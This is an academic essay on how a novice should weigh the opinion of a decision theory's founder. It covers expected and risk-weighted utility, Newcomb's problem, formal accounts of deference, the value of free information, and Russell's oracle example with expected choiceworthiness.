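# Trusting an Authority on the Theory Used to Decide Whom to Trust

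## How the circle arises

Decision theory is the study of how a person ought to choose when the results of the options are uncertain. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have proposed many conflicting theories of it, and several of the founders still argue for their own. A novice who wants to know whether one of these theories is right, but lacks the time or the mathematics to settle the matter alone, has an obvious reason to give some weight to the opinion of its founder, who has spent years on it. The novice then has to decide how much, balancing the risk of wasting what the founder knows against the risk of leaving the question to the person with the largest stake in one answer. That looks like a decision under uncertainty, and the novice doesn't yet have a theory for making such decisions.

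This problem has no standard treatment. Philosophers have written about deference to experts, uncertainty over which decision theory is correct, and using a decision theory to choose a decision theory. These literatures are mostly separate, and none fully covers the novice's question.

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone with credence 0.6 in rain thinks rain is 60% likely. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. To defer to someone is to let their opinion replace or shift one's own, and the degree of deference is how far one's opinion moves toward theirs. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) starts with complete deference to a weather forecaster. Given that the forecaster's credence in rain is 60%, Elga's is also 60%. Most deference is partial. Suppose the novice has credence 0.2 in the founder's theory and the founder has credence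 0.9. Moving to 0.9 is complete deference, staying at 0.2 is no deference, and moving to 0.55 is halfway between them.

*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) defines a decision theory as a function. The function takes a set of options and some of a person's attitudes, such as credences, utilities and perhaps an attitude to risk, and returns those options that it is rational for the person to take.

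### Two theories and one coin

The orthodox theory is expected utility theory, or EU. According to EU, a person should multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and take an option with the highest total:

$$EU(o) = \sum_i p(s_i)\,u(o, s_i)$$

Here $o$ is an option, the $s_i$ are the possible states of the world, $p(s_i)$ is the person's credence in $s_i$, and $u(o, s_i)$ is the utility of choosing $o$ if $s_i$ is the actual state.

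Pettigrew's example is a choice between 1 unit of utility for certain and a fair coin toss that gives 3 units on heads and nothing on tails. The certain option has an expected utility of 1. The toss has an expected utility of (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5, so a follower of EU must choose the toss.

Plenty of sensible people would take the sure thing. If the prizes were dollars, EU could accommodate them, since a third dollar may matter less to someone than the first. But the prizes are already in units of utility, so that explanation has gone. Risk-weighted expected utility theory, or REU, is for people who still want the sure thing. List the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots \le u_n$, and let $P_i$ be the probability of getting at least $u_i$. Then

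$$REU(o) = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

The person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function $r$ of its probability. This function runs from $r(0) = 0$ to $r(1) = 1$ and expresses the person's attitude to risk. With $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. With $r(p) = p^2$, an even chance gets a weight of only 0.25, so the coin is worth 0 + (0.25 × 3) = 0.75. The sure thing is worth 1, so a follower of REU with this risk function turns the coin down.

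REU's founder, the philosopher Lara Buchak, set it out in a 2013 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), REU generalises a theory that John Quiggin published in 1982. Buchak claims that people who follow REU are rational. Other experts reject this, including Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who hold that only people who follow EU are rational. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* replies to these two and maintains the original claim. A novice who asks either Buchak or Pettigrew will therefore get a firm opinion, but the two opinions conflict.

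The coin can also stand for a bet on an expert. Suppose that acting on a founder's advice brings 3 if the founder is right and 0 if the founder is wrong, that ignoring the advice brings a safe 1, and that the novice gives the founder an even chance of being right. A novice who follows EU acts on the advice, but one who follows REU with $r(p) = p^2$ doesn't. The EU novice needs the chance that the founder is right to exceed about 33%, while the REU novice needs it to exceed about 58%, where $3p^2 = 1$. If the founder is Buchak, then, oddly, a novice who already accepts Buchak's theory relies on Buchak less than one who rejects it. This reverses if the payoffs are swapped, so that taking the advice is safe and ignoring it is the gamble, because the REU novice is then the one who takes the advice.

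### Newcomb's problem

EU and REU differ over how to combine probabilities with utilities. Decision theorists also disagree about which probabilities to use when an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, present it with these numbers, letting dollars stand for utility. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has put the million in B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only B. The contents of B are fixed before the agent chooses.

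| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it causes. The act can't change what is already in B. If the agent's credence that B is full is $q$, then taking only B is worth $1,000,000q$ and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + 1,000$, which is $1,000 more for any $q$. So an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000, because the predictor foresaw the choice. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave an early statement of the theory in 1978.

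Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 work, assesses an act by what it is evidence for. Taking only B is very good evidence that B is full, so its value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is equally good evidence that B is empty, so its value is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Someone who follows EDT therefore takes only B.

Functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates an act by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure produced that act. A good predictor uses an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, so the prediction and the choice are like the answers of two calculators doing the same sum. In Newcomb's problem, an agent following FDT therefore takes only B, as under EDT. The two theories give different answers in the smoking lesion problem, where an imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives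 them a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding the cancer 1,000,000. An agent following the standard version of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An agent following FDT smokes, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of anyone's reasoning. An agent following CDT also smokes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who founded FDT, credit two earlier theories among its forerunners. Wei Dai (2009) founded the first, now known as updateless decision theory, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. An agent following this theory considers every program that might contain its decision algorithm and asks what would happen in them if the algorithm gave one output rather than another. Dai wrote the post partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish a rival idea, timeless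 decision theory, any time soon, and drew on other people's suggestions on the forum as well as some original ones. Yudkowsky (2010) set out that rival theory at length the next year in *Timeless Decision Theory*. An agent following it chooses as though controlling the output of the abstract computation that its reasoning carries out. Yudkowsky argued that followers of CDT and EDT would choose to imitate such an agent on a large class of problems if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares have critics, and the dispute over FDT is a good test of how a novice should treat the word of a theory's founder.

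Experts do not agree about Newcomb's problem. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists in the survey's main group favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one. Among the 1,071 philosophers of all specialisms who answered, the split was 39% to 31%.

### Where a decision theory enters a judgement of trust

A decision theory can affect the novice's judgement of the founder in three ways: through the definition of deference, the choice of whether to consult the founder, and the standard for scoring the founder's success.

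The definition comes from Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*. On their account, a person defers to an expert when, for any decision, the person would rather let the expert's probabilities settle it than use their own. They liken this to granting power of attorney. They use EU to define the preference. By the person's own calculation, following the expert must have at least as high an expected utility as any option the person could pick directly. They do not have the founder of a decision theory in mind. But if a follower of REU wrote the definition with risk-weighted values in place of expected ones, the result would be a different definition, and an expert who met one might not meet the other.

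Consulting the founder is an act like any other. It takes time, may use other resources, and can change what the novice does next, for better or worse. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) describes Rita, who is unsure whether EU or REU is correct and can ask an infallible oracle. In this case, asking is not the best option under EU or REU, although it is under another rule that Russell formulates. Since even an infallible authority on decision theory isn't automatically worth asking, neither is a founder who might be wrong.

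Suppose the novice ignores credentials and looks at results in Newcomb's problem instead. Followers of FDT tend to get a million, and followers of CDT a thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares count this in favour of FDT, since they measure a theory by the utility its followers would get on average if they faced the problem repeatedly. The causal decision theorist James Joyce gives the standard reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that nobody should think less of a rational agent for doing badly in such a case. Both sides accept the payoffs but disagree about whether the million is a mark of success, so more results can't settle the dispute.

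The same difficulty arises with the coin. Suppose a follower of REU, with $r(p) = p^2$, must choose between a sure 1 and a bet that pays 3 on heads, and then between a sure 1 and a bet that pays 3 on tails of the same toss. Someone who decides each case separately takes the sure thing both times and ends with 2, when taking both bets would have brought 3 however the coin fell. Pettigrew, a critic of the theory, still thinks this kind of argument against it proves too little, because a rule that does badly in one situation may make up for it in others. Finding out whether it does requires weighing performance in some situations against performance in the rest, which requires a decision theory.

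### Circles and regresses

A circle forms when the novice uses a theory to decide how much weight to give its founder's word, then becomes more confident in the theory because the founder endorses it. Each step may be reasonable on its own, but a novice who started with a rival theory might reason similarly about that theory's founder and end up just as confident. Using a theory to judge its founder can also count against the founder, as it did when following REU led the novice to decline to bet on Buchak's advice.

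A novice who refuses to judge the founder by the founder's own theory may look for a neutral rule about whom to trust. But picking that rule over its rivals seems to require a further rule, which also has to be picked from among rivals, and so on. The result is a regress, which, unlike the circle, never returns to its starting point. Russell discusses a standard version of this objection, in which someone can doubt even the correct theory of choice under uncertainty about theories, and then appears to need another theory to handle that doubt. Pettigrew meets the objection when asking how well a decision theory serves as a means to a person's ends, because answering would first require an account of which means it is rational to use, and such an account is itself a decision theory.

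The circle and the regress call for different remedies. The circle lacks independent support, so evidence about the founder from outside the theory would help, if there is any. More evidence doesn't stop the regress, because the novice needs a rule to interpret that evidence too. The question for the regress is whether a person needs a justified rule before they can reasonably begin.

### The objection that deference concerns belief

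One could object that all this mistakes what deference is. Deference concerns belief, and one can adjust a belief without deciding anything. Elga's definition of complete deference has only credences in it. If $P$ is the person's credence function and $P'$ is one that the advisor may have, then for any proposition $H$

$$P(H \mid \text{advisor has } P') = P'(H)$$

This view involves no utilities or choices. Both novices who faced the bet on the founder thought the founder had an even chance of being right, so on this view they trusted the founder equally and differed only in what they would stake on it.

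This objection mostly succeeds against the definition of deference. Dorst and colleagues prove that their decision-based condition is equivalent to requiring that the person expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as their own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy. So even their account need not mention decisions, though "expect" still means averaging by probability, as EU does with utilities.

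The objection doesn't affect the choice of whether to consult the founder, since asking someone a question is an act. It also doesn't affect how success is scored, for a reason specific to this subject. Elga separates how to use an advisor's opinion, given a rating of the advisor's judgement, from how to arrive at that rating, and on the second question he has "no substantive answer to offer". A novice can rate a weather forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the rain. But the founder's claims are about which choices are rational, and whether the million in the opaque box supports them depends on which theory of rational choice is correct. Even a novice who never intends to bet, and only wants true beliefs about decision theory, still has to decide whether that record supports the founder.

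## How an account of deference can depend on a decision theory

Elga's definition of complete deference, on which a person's credence matches the expert's, is a version of the Reflection principle. Bas van Fraassen's original principle concerned a person's own future self. Given that tomorrow I will be 25% confident of rain, I should be 25% confident of it now. A novice who could apply this principle to a founder would have an account of deference that did not depend on any decision theory. But the principle fails for experts who doubt themselves, and the most developed repair depends on expected utility.

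### Experts, gurus and partial deference

Someone who copies the forecaster's credence defers both to the forecaster's information and to the forecaster's judgement, meaning the way the forecaster draws conclusions from that information. These can come apart. Elga imagines having secretly seeded the clouds for rain, while the forecaster, who doesn't know this, has a credence in rain of only 5%. Copying the 5% would be a mistake. Elga should instead adopt the credence that the forecaster would have on learning about the seeding. In Elga's terms, an adviser whose actual opinions one copies is an expert, and an adviser whose opinions one first corrects for one's own extra information, $X$, is a guru:

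$$P(H \mid \text{advisor has } P') = P'(H \mid X)$$

A novice could treat a founder as a guru. If the founder's credence in the theory is 0.9, and the novice has read an objection the founder hasn't seen, the novice should ask what the founder's credence would be after reading it. That still assumes the founder would weigh the objection properly, which is a lot to assume when the objection is to the founder's own theory.

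Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. It is reasonable to believe a forecaster who is confident of snow, but not one who is confident that it will rain eggplants. Also, nobody should be certain that they can pick out good advisers.

On Elga's account of partial deference, how much a person should defer depends on what they expected before thinking through the disputed question. If someone expects a friend to be wrong in 80% of their disagreements in hot weather, because the friend can't think straight in the heat, they should be 80% confident that the friend is wrong when such a disagreement occurs. Similarly, a novice might expect a founder to be right in 90% of their disagreements about decision theory in general, but in only 60% of those about the founder's own theory. If they then disagree about that theory, the novice should be 60% confident that the founder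 is right.

Elga excludes the detailed reasoning about the disputed question from the circumstances. Otherwise people could count each disagreement as the other person's mistake and, after enough disagreements, conclude that they were the better judge without ever checking an answer.

### Experts who doubt themselves

An expert is called modest if they are less than certain that theirs are the opinions to defer to. Dorst's *Evidence* gives a simple example in which Reflection fails because an expert is modest. A panel has two members, Imani and a colleague, and one of them is the expert. Imani is certain that it's Imani, the colleague is 50-50, and both know all this. If the colleague learns that the expert, whoever that is, has credence 0.5 that Imani is the expert, then under Reflection the colleague's credence should also be 0.5. But Imani's credence is 1, so the expert must be the colleague,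 whose credence that it's Imani should be 0.

A founder who has some doubt about the theory can be modest in this sense if the expert is whoever is right about the theory. Suppose a founder has credence 0.9 in the theory and a critic has credence 0.2. The expert is the founder if the theory is correct and the critic if it isn't. The novice knows all this and has credence 0.5 in the theory. If the novice learns that the expert's credence is 0.9, they can infer that the expert is the founder and therefore that the theory is correct. The novice's credence should then rise to 1, whereas Reflection would put it at 0.9.

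Several philosophers have proposed a fix, New Reflection, which amounts to treating the expert as a guru, where the extra information is that this person is the expert. A founder who learned that would become certain of the theory, and so should the novice. The fix works here, but Dorst and colleagues show that it also permits deference to advisers whom nobody should follow. For example, an expert's credence in a claim might be 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it's false. Someone undecided about the claim can satisfy New Reflection toward this expert while knowing that the expert would lose any even-money bet on it.

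### Deference as handing over decisions

Dorst and colleagues therefore start from the bets, which is why they define deference as a preference for letting the expert's opinions settle any decision. They call this principle Value. Let $E_N$ stand for expected utility by the novice's probabilities. Given a set of options, let $S$ be the policy of taking whichever option has the highest expected utility by the expert's probabilities, whatever those turn out to be. Value requires that, for every set of options and every option $O$ in it,

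$$E_N(S) \ge E_N(O)$$

The founder and the critic pass this test. Suppose the novice can take either a bet that wins 1 if the theory is correct and loses 1 if it isn't, or the opposite bet. The novice has credence 0.5 in the theory, so expects 0 from either bet. If the expert chooses, the novice wins 1 whether or not the theory is correct, since the founder would bet on it and the critic against it. If the backward expert chose, the novice would lose 1 every time. So Value allows deference to modest experts but not to backward ones.

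Value defines deference to an expert but doesn't help anyone find one, which is a problem in practice. "The expert" here is a description, like "whoever is right", and the novice can't hand a decision to whoever is right without first finding out who that is.

Since Value covers every possible decision, it is awkward to check. Dorst and colleagues prove it equivalent to a condition on opinions, Total Trust. With $E_A$ for the expert's estimate, the condition is that for any quantity $X$ and any threshold $t$,

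$$E_N(X \mid E_A(X) \ge t) \ge t$$

Total Trust requires that if the novice learns that the expert's estimate of something is at least $t$, the novice's own estimate should be at least $t$ too. The founder's estimate of the payoff of the bet on the theory is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the novice learns that the expert's estimate is at least 0.8, the expert must be the founder, so the novice's estimate rises to 1. This satisfies Total Trust because the novice may end up more confident than the expert, whereas Reflection required their estimates to match exactly.

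The theorem assumes finitely many possibilities, precise credences for everyone, and one definite set of credences for the expert in each possibility. It also depends on letting $X$ be any quantity. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possibilities in which a person trusts the expert's probability for every claim, even conditional on other claims. But the person expects to lose 0.26 on a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13, while the expert would take the bet in all three possibilities. So someone may trust an adviser on each separate claim and still be right, by their own lights, not to let the adviser manage their money.

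The proof also implies that a novice can defer to an expert only if the novice's credences are an average of those the expert might have. In the founder and critic case, the novice's initial credence in the theory must therefore be between 0.2 and 0.9. Consider a novice at 0.1 who can take a bet that gains 0.85 if the theory is correct and loses 0.15 if it isn't. The founder and the critic would both accept it, but this novice expects to lose 0.05. A novice more sceptical than the critic can't defer to the pair in this sense, even if they respect both.

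### Deference on some questions only

Most deference is local: it covers some questions and leaves out others. Dorst and colleagues observe that people defer to political opponents about what a favourite news network says but not about whether it's correct. A novice can likewise defer to Buchak on what REU implies but not on whether it is the right theory. Deferring on what REU implies isn't circular, because the mathematics of REU is the same for someone who rejects it.

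Local Value covers only decisions whose payoffs depend on the answer to the question at issue. It is easier to satisfy than local Reflection, even when the expert has no self-doubt. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, the question has a yes-or-no answer and the novice is 50% confident of yes. The expert is correctly certain of yes a quarter of the time and correctly certain of no another quarter. The other half of the time, the expert is 60% confident of yes when the novice thinks 50% would be correct. Local Reflection fails because the novice should stay at 50% on hearing "60%". But the novice would still let the expert decide any bet on the question, because the cases of certainty more than make up for the slight overconfidence. By this standard, a novice can defer to a founder whom they know to be somewhat too keen on the theory.

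Dorst and colleagues prove that Value and Total Trust are equivalent for deference on every question at once. For local deference, they prove that Value implies Total Trust and conjecture the converse.

### Where expected utility enters

Value involves two calculations of expected utility. The first uses the expert's probabilities to determine which option the expert recommends. In the second, the novice evaluates the policy of following those recommendations.

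The expert's calculation also depends on a decision theory, which is easy to overlook. Suppose an adviser follows REU with $r(p) = p^2$ and a novice follows EU. They agree about every probability, so the novice satisfies Value toward the adviser. But the novice would not let the adviser make the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a coin toss for 3, because the adviser would turn down the toss, which the novice prefers. Letting the adviser decide means accepting the adviser's decision rule as well as the adviser's probabilities. Dorst and colleagues' slogan, "deferring opinions is deferring decisions", holds between people who share a decision theory, which a novice and the founder of a rival theory do not.

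Applying the definition to REU shows that the novice's own calculation also matters. Suppose the novice can choose between a bet on two fair coin tosses and a guaranteed 23.

| First coin | Second coin | Bet | Sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 96 | 23 |
| Heads | Tails | 0 | 23 |
| Tails | Heads | 32 | 23 |
| Tails | Tails | 32 | 23 |

An adviser will know how the first coin landed and offers to report it, truthfully and for free, before the novice chooses. The novice believes the adviser completely, so Reflection holds. If the novice follows REU with $r(p) = p^2$, the bet is worth this much in advance:

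$$REU(\text{bet}) = 0 + r(\tfrac{3}{4}) \times 32 + r(\tfrac{1}{4}) \times 64 = 18 + 4 = 22$$

Without the adviser, the novice takes the sure 23. If the adviser reports heads, the bet becomes an even chance of 96 or nothing, worth 0.25 × 96 = 24. If the adviser reports tails, it's worth 32. Both are more than 23, so the novice would always bet after listening. But before listening, the novice values the bet at only 22, which is 1 less than the sure 23. The novice would therefore give up anything less than 1 unit to avoid listening.

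An EU novice values the bet at 40 before hearing the report, and at 48 or 32 afterwards. This novice bets either way and loses nothing by listening.

Both novices have the same credences and completely believe what the adviser says, but only the EU novice is willing to let the adviser's probabilities determine the choice. If Value were defined with REU instead of EU, the REU novice wouldn't count as deferring to an adviser they believe completely.

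One could object that the REU novice should plan to listen and then bet only if the report is tails. This plan gives an even chance of 23 or 32, which is worth 23 + (0.25 × 9) = 25.25, more than refusing to listen. But on hearing heads, the novice will value the bet at 24 and want to take it. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, assume that rational people foresee such changes of preference and plan around them, which is called sophisticated choice. They note that a resolute chooser, who sticks to the original plan, needn't avoid evidence. But resolute choice doesn't fix the definition of deference, because a novice who hears heads and turns down the bet to stick to an earlier plan isn't letting the adviser's probabilities decide.

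### Free information

The EU novice's willingness to listen is an instance of a theorem that philosophers usually credit to I. J. Good (1967). Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson proved the central result in 1931. The theorem concerns someone who faces a decision and can first learn, without any loss of utility, which of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true. They will update by conditionalising, so their new credence in any claim will be their old credence in it given what they've learned. By their current expected utility, learning and then choosing is never worse than choosing at once, and strictly better if they might learn something that makes their original choice no longer the best.

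This isn't obvious, because true information can lead someone to a worse choice. In Pettigrew's example, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors has a utility of 8, and going out has a utility of 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so the person stays in. If they learn that it isn't raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10 and they go. If it turns out to be windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. They should still find out whether it's raining if they can, because finding out has an expected utility of (2/3 × 10) + (1/3 × 8), or about 9.3, against 8 for staying in without finding out.

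The theorem depends on Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. If a person would prefer an option after learning that a claim is true, and also after learning that it is false, they should prefer it already. The REU novice violates this principle because they would prefer the bet after learning heads and after learning tails, but prefer the sure 23 before learning either. Campbell-Moore and Salow report Peter Wakker's 1988 proof that, given sophisticated choice, no theory that permits violations of the principle can guarantee that free evidence is worth having.

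Buchak accepts this consequence and, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), explains it by the risk of misleading evidence. In the two-coin case, a report of heads will lead the novice to bet, and if the second coin then lands tails, the novice gets nothing instead of 23. The chance of being led right always compensates for the chance of being led wrong if the novice follows EU, but it may not if the novice gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

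Good's theorem can fail for reasons other than attitudes to risk. Pettigrew describes a result of Michael Nielsen's about theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it. The theorem holds for some causal decision theories of this type but not for evidential decision theory. So causal and evidential decision theorists, who disagree about Newcomb's problem, can also disagree about whether to hear a free and truthful report. All of these results concern learning empirical facts, such as how a coin landed, not learning which decision theory is correct.

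### Defining deference by accuracy

The natural reply is to take decisions out of the definition and keep only the equivalent condition, that the novice expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as the novice's own. This reply depends heavily on which measures of accuracy count as reasonable, because the proof of equivalence by Dorst and colleagues requires the novice to expect this on every reasonable measure. The most popular measure, the Brier score, isn't enough on its own.

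Campbell-Moore and Salow's version of the Brier score is minus the squared distance between a credence in a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.8 scores −0.04 if the claim is true and −0.64 if it is false. The Brier score is preferable to simpler measures because it is proper, which means that people with coherent credences always expect their own credence to score better than any particular alternative. Without this property, caring about accuracy would make people change their credences for no reason.

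However, the property no longer holds if we calculate that expectation with REU instead of EU. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020) describe what happens in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*. With $r(p) = p^2$ and the Brier score, someone with credence 0.8 does best, by their own risk-weighted calculation, to move to 0.64. From there they do best to move to 0.5, where they stop, having learned nothing along the way. Intuitively, they move toward the middle because they care most about the worst case, and a credence near the middle limits how wrong they can be.

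A follower of REU therefore needs another measure. For $r(p) = p^2$, Campbell-Moore and Salow offer one that divides the Brier score by the larger of the credence and 1 minus the credence. On that measure, a follower of REU with a credence of 0.8 has no incentive to change it. But they also report Pettigrew's earlier finding that no single measure has the required property for both this attitude to risk and the neutral one. Which measures of accuracy are reasonable for a person thus depends on how that person should handle risk, and EU and REU differ on that.

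The new measure doesn't restore the willingness to listen, either. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that, for people who avoid risk in Buchak's way, avoiding evidence can be sensible even when the aim is to have accurate beliefs. Buchak had suggested that it might be sensible only in practice. In their example, someone has credence 0.65 in a claim, and a free piece of evidence will move it to 0.7 or 0.6, with equal probability. By expected Brier score, looking is slightly better than not looking, at −0.2250 against −0.2275. By risk-weighted expectation and the measure for $r(p) = p^2$, looking is worse, at −0.470 against −0.455. An REU novice who cared only about the truth would therefore decline to hear an adviser whose report was this weak.

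Causal and evidential decision theorists may also disagree about accuracy. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, discusses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the earlier waking. Briggs uses bets and accuracy measures to argue that causal decision theorists should favour the approach that gives the sleeper a credence of 1/3 in heads on waking, and evidential decision theorists the one that gives 1/2. If Briggs is right, an adviser's decision theory can affect even the credence the adviser reports.

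Some deference doesn't depend on a decision theory. In the founder and critic case, the expert's credence is nearer the truth than the novice's 0.5 whether or not the theory is correct, so any sensible measure will count it as more accurate. An REU novice would also let the expert choose how to bet on the theory as readily as an EU novice would, because the expert's choice never pays less than the novice's own. But the case is artificial, since it defines the expert as whichever person is right. An actual founder with credence 0.9 is nearer the truth than the novice if the theory is correct and further from it if it isn't. The novice has to weigh these possibilities, and EU and REU are rival rules for doing that.

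The dependence is also limited when it comes to revising beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if considerations of accuracy support any method of revision for risk-sensitive people, they support conditionalising, the same method that followers of EU use. So an EU novice and an REU novice who start with the same credences and both hear what the founder says should end up with the same credence in the founder's theory, though they may still disagree about whether to ask the founder.

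## Whether to consult a perfect authority on decision theory

One reason not to consult a founder is that founders make mistakes. We can set that reason aside by imagining an adviser on decision theory who is never wrong. Even then, it is surprisingly hard to show that a novice should consult the adviser.

### Rita and the oracle

In Russell's example, Rita can trade a sticker for a coin toss that wins her a coffee mug on heads and nothing on tails. The mug has a utility of 96 for her, the sticker 32, and having neither 0. Rita knows that the correct decision theory is either EU or REU with $r(p) = p^2$, and she has credence 0.5 in each. Before deciding whether to gamble, she can ask an oracle which theory is correct. The answer is free, and she is sure to act on it.

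If the oracle names EU, Rita will gamble, because the toss has an expected utility of 48. If it names REU, she will keep the sticker, because the toss has a risk-weighted value of only 24. Asking is therefore a third option, with its own payoff in each of four equally likely states.

| | EU correct, heads | EU correct, tails | REU correct, heads | REU correct, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 96 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
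| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Oracle | 96 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The expected utility of asking is (96 + 0 + 32 + 32)/4 = 40, which is less than the 48 from gambling at once. Its risk-weighted value is

$$REU(\text{Oracle}) = 0 + r(\tfrac{3}{4}) \times 32 + r(\tfrac{1}{4}) \times 64 = 18 + 4 = 22$$

which is less than the 32 from passing at once. So Rita shouldn't ask if EU is correct, and she shouldn't ask if REU is correct. Under REU, asking is worse even than gambling in ignorance, although it halves the chance that she ends up gambling.

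Russell explains that consulting the oracle amounts to a mixed strategy. The oracle's answer has nothing to do with how the coin will land, so from Rita's point of view, asking is like tossing a second coin to decide whether to bet on the first. Under both EU and risk-averse REU, such a mixture is never worth more than the better of its two options.

Good's theorem, that free information is always worth having for followers of EU, doesn't help here because it applies only to people who are certain they will keep maximising expected utility after they learn something. Rita isn't certain she will, since she may learn that EU is false.

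EU does account for Rita's uncertainty, so that isn't the source of the problem either. Suppose someone offers her a side bet on which she gains 10 if the oracle names REU and loses 2 if it names EU. The bet has an expected utility of 4, so by EU she should take it, even though she is sure to lose it if EU is correct. EU treats the question of which theory is correct like any other unknown fact, but it gives no weight to how good an option is by REU's standard.

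Most people will still feel that Rita should ask. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues give a more dramatic example in *The Evidentialist's Wager*. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only B, and otherwise nothing. For $5, the agent can buy a book from the year 10,000 that states the correct decision theory, with arguments that convince everyone who reads them. Under EDT, buying the book and then taking only B is $5 worse than just taking B. Under CDT, buying it and then taking both boxes is $5 worse than just taking both. So neither theory favours buying the book, though with lives at stake it seems reckless not to. MacAskill and colleagues infer that what a person ought to do, in at least one sense of "ought", depends on their uncertainty about decision theory.

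Russell points out that if Rita ought to ask, then neither EU nor REU is the correct theory for her, contrary to what the example assumed. A theory on which she ought to ask is a third competitor, so it can't be a neutral way to decide between the other two.

### Averaging the theories

An obvious candidate for that third theory is a hedge: let each theory affect the choice, in proportion to how probable it is and how much is at stake if it's correct. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, applies this idea to CDT and EDT. An option's value is its value according to each theory, weighted by one's credence in that theory, and added up. Robert Nozick had proposed a similar weighting in 1993, but Nozick's weights express how much normative force each theory has, not how likely it is to be correct. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*,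 defend the general rule for uncertainty about norms of any kind. In Russell's notation, where $V_i(A)$ is the value of option $A$ according to theory $i$, the Expected Choiceworthiness of $A$ is

$$EC(A) = \sum_i P(V_i \text{ is correct}) \times V_i(A)$$

For Rita, the hedged value of each option is the plain average of its EU and REU. Gambling gets (48 + 24)/2 = 36, passing gets 32, and asking the oracle gets (40 + 22)/2 = 31, so asking ranks last.

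A different kind of average wouldn't help. Gambling scores higher than asking under both EU (48 to 40) and REU (24 to 22), so any rule that follows the theories when they all agree must also rank gambling above asking. These rules include acting on whichever theory one thinks most probable, and several proposals for treating the theories as voters.

### Counting each theory only where it is correct

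EU gives the oracle a low value because, in half of the possible states, asking leads Rita to keep her sticker when the gamble has the higher expected utility. But those are the states in which EU is false. Russell suggests ignoring EU's verdict on them, and likewise ignoring REU's verdict on states in which REU is false. The result is Expected Conditional Choiceworthiness:

$$ECC(A) = \sum_i P(V_i \text{ is correct}) \times V_i(A \mid V_i \text{ is correct})$$

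If EU is correct, asking leads Rita to gamble, which is worth 48 by EU. If REU is correct, asking leads her to pass, which is worth 32 by REU. The average is 40. The values of gambling and passing don't change, because their payoffs are the same whichever theory is correct.

| Rule | Gamble | Pass | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 48 | 32 | 40 |
| REU | 24 | 32 | 22 |
| Unconditional average (EC) | 36 | 32 | 31 |
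| Conditional average (ECC) | 36 | 32 | 40 |

Russell compares replacing EC with ECC to replacing Reflection with New Reflection, because ECC uses the value that each theory gives an option on the supposition that the theory is correct.

The book from the future shows how much the change matters. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the reader has credence 0.5 in each theory. Under EDT, taking only B is worth 9.9 lives and taking both boxes 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, taking both is better by exactly 1 life. If we ignore the $5, reading the book is half a life better than simply taking B on the conditional average, but 1.95 lives worse on the unconditional average. MacAskill and colleagues don't commit themselves to a particular rule for hedging, which helps their position, because under the simplest rule the reader shouldn't read the book.

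ECC isn't the only rule that favours oracles, and Russell proves what all such rules have in common. Say that a rule values normative information if learning which theory is correct, and then doing what it recommends, always ranks at least as high as any option chosen without asking. In the stronger version of this principle, asking ranks strictly higher unless the option was already certain to be best whichever theory is correct. Russell shows that a rule values normative information if and only if its overall ranking of options has the form

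$$f(u_1(A), u_2(A), \dots)$$

where each $u_i$ represents theory $i$'s ranking on the supposition that theory $i$ is correct, and $f$ never goes down when one of the $u_i$ goes up. For the stronger version, $f$ must go up whenever any of them does.

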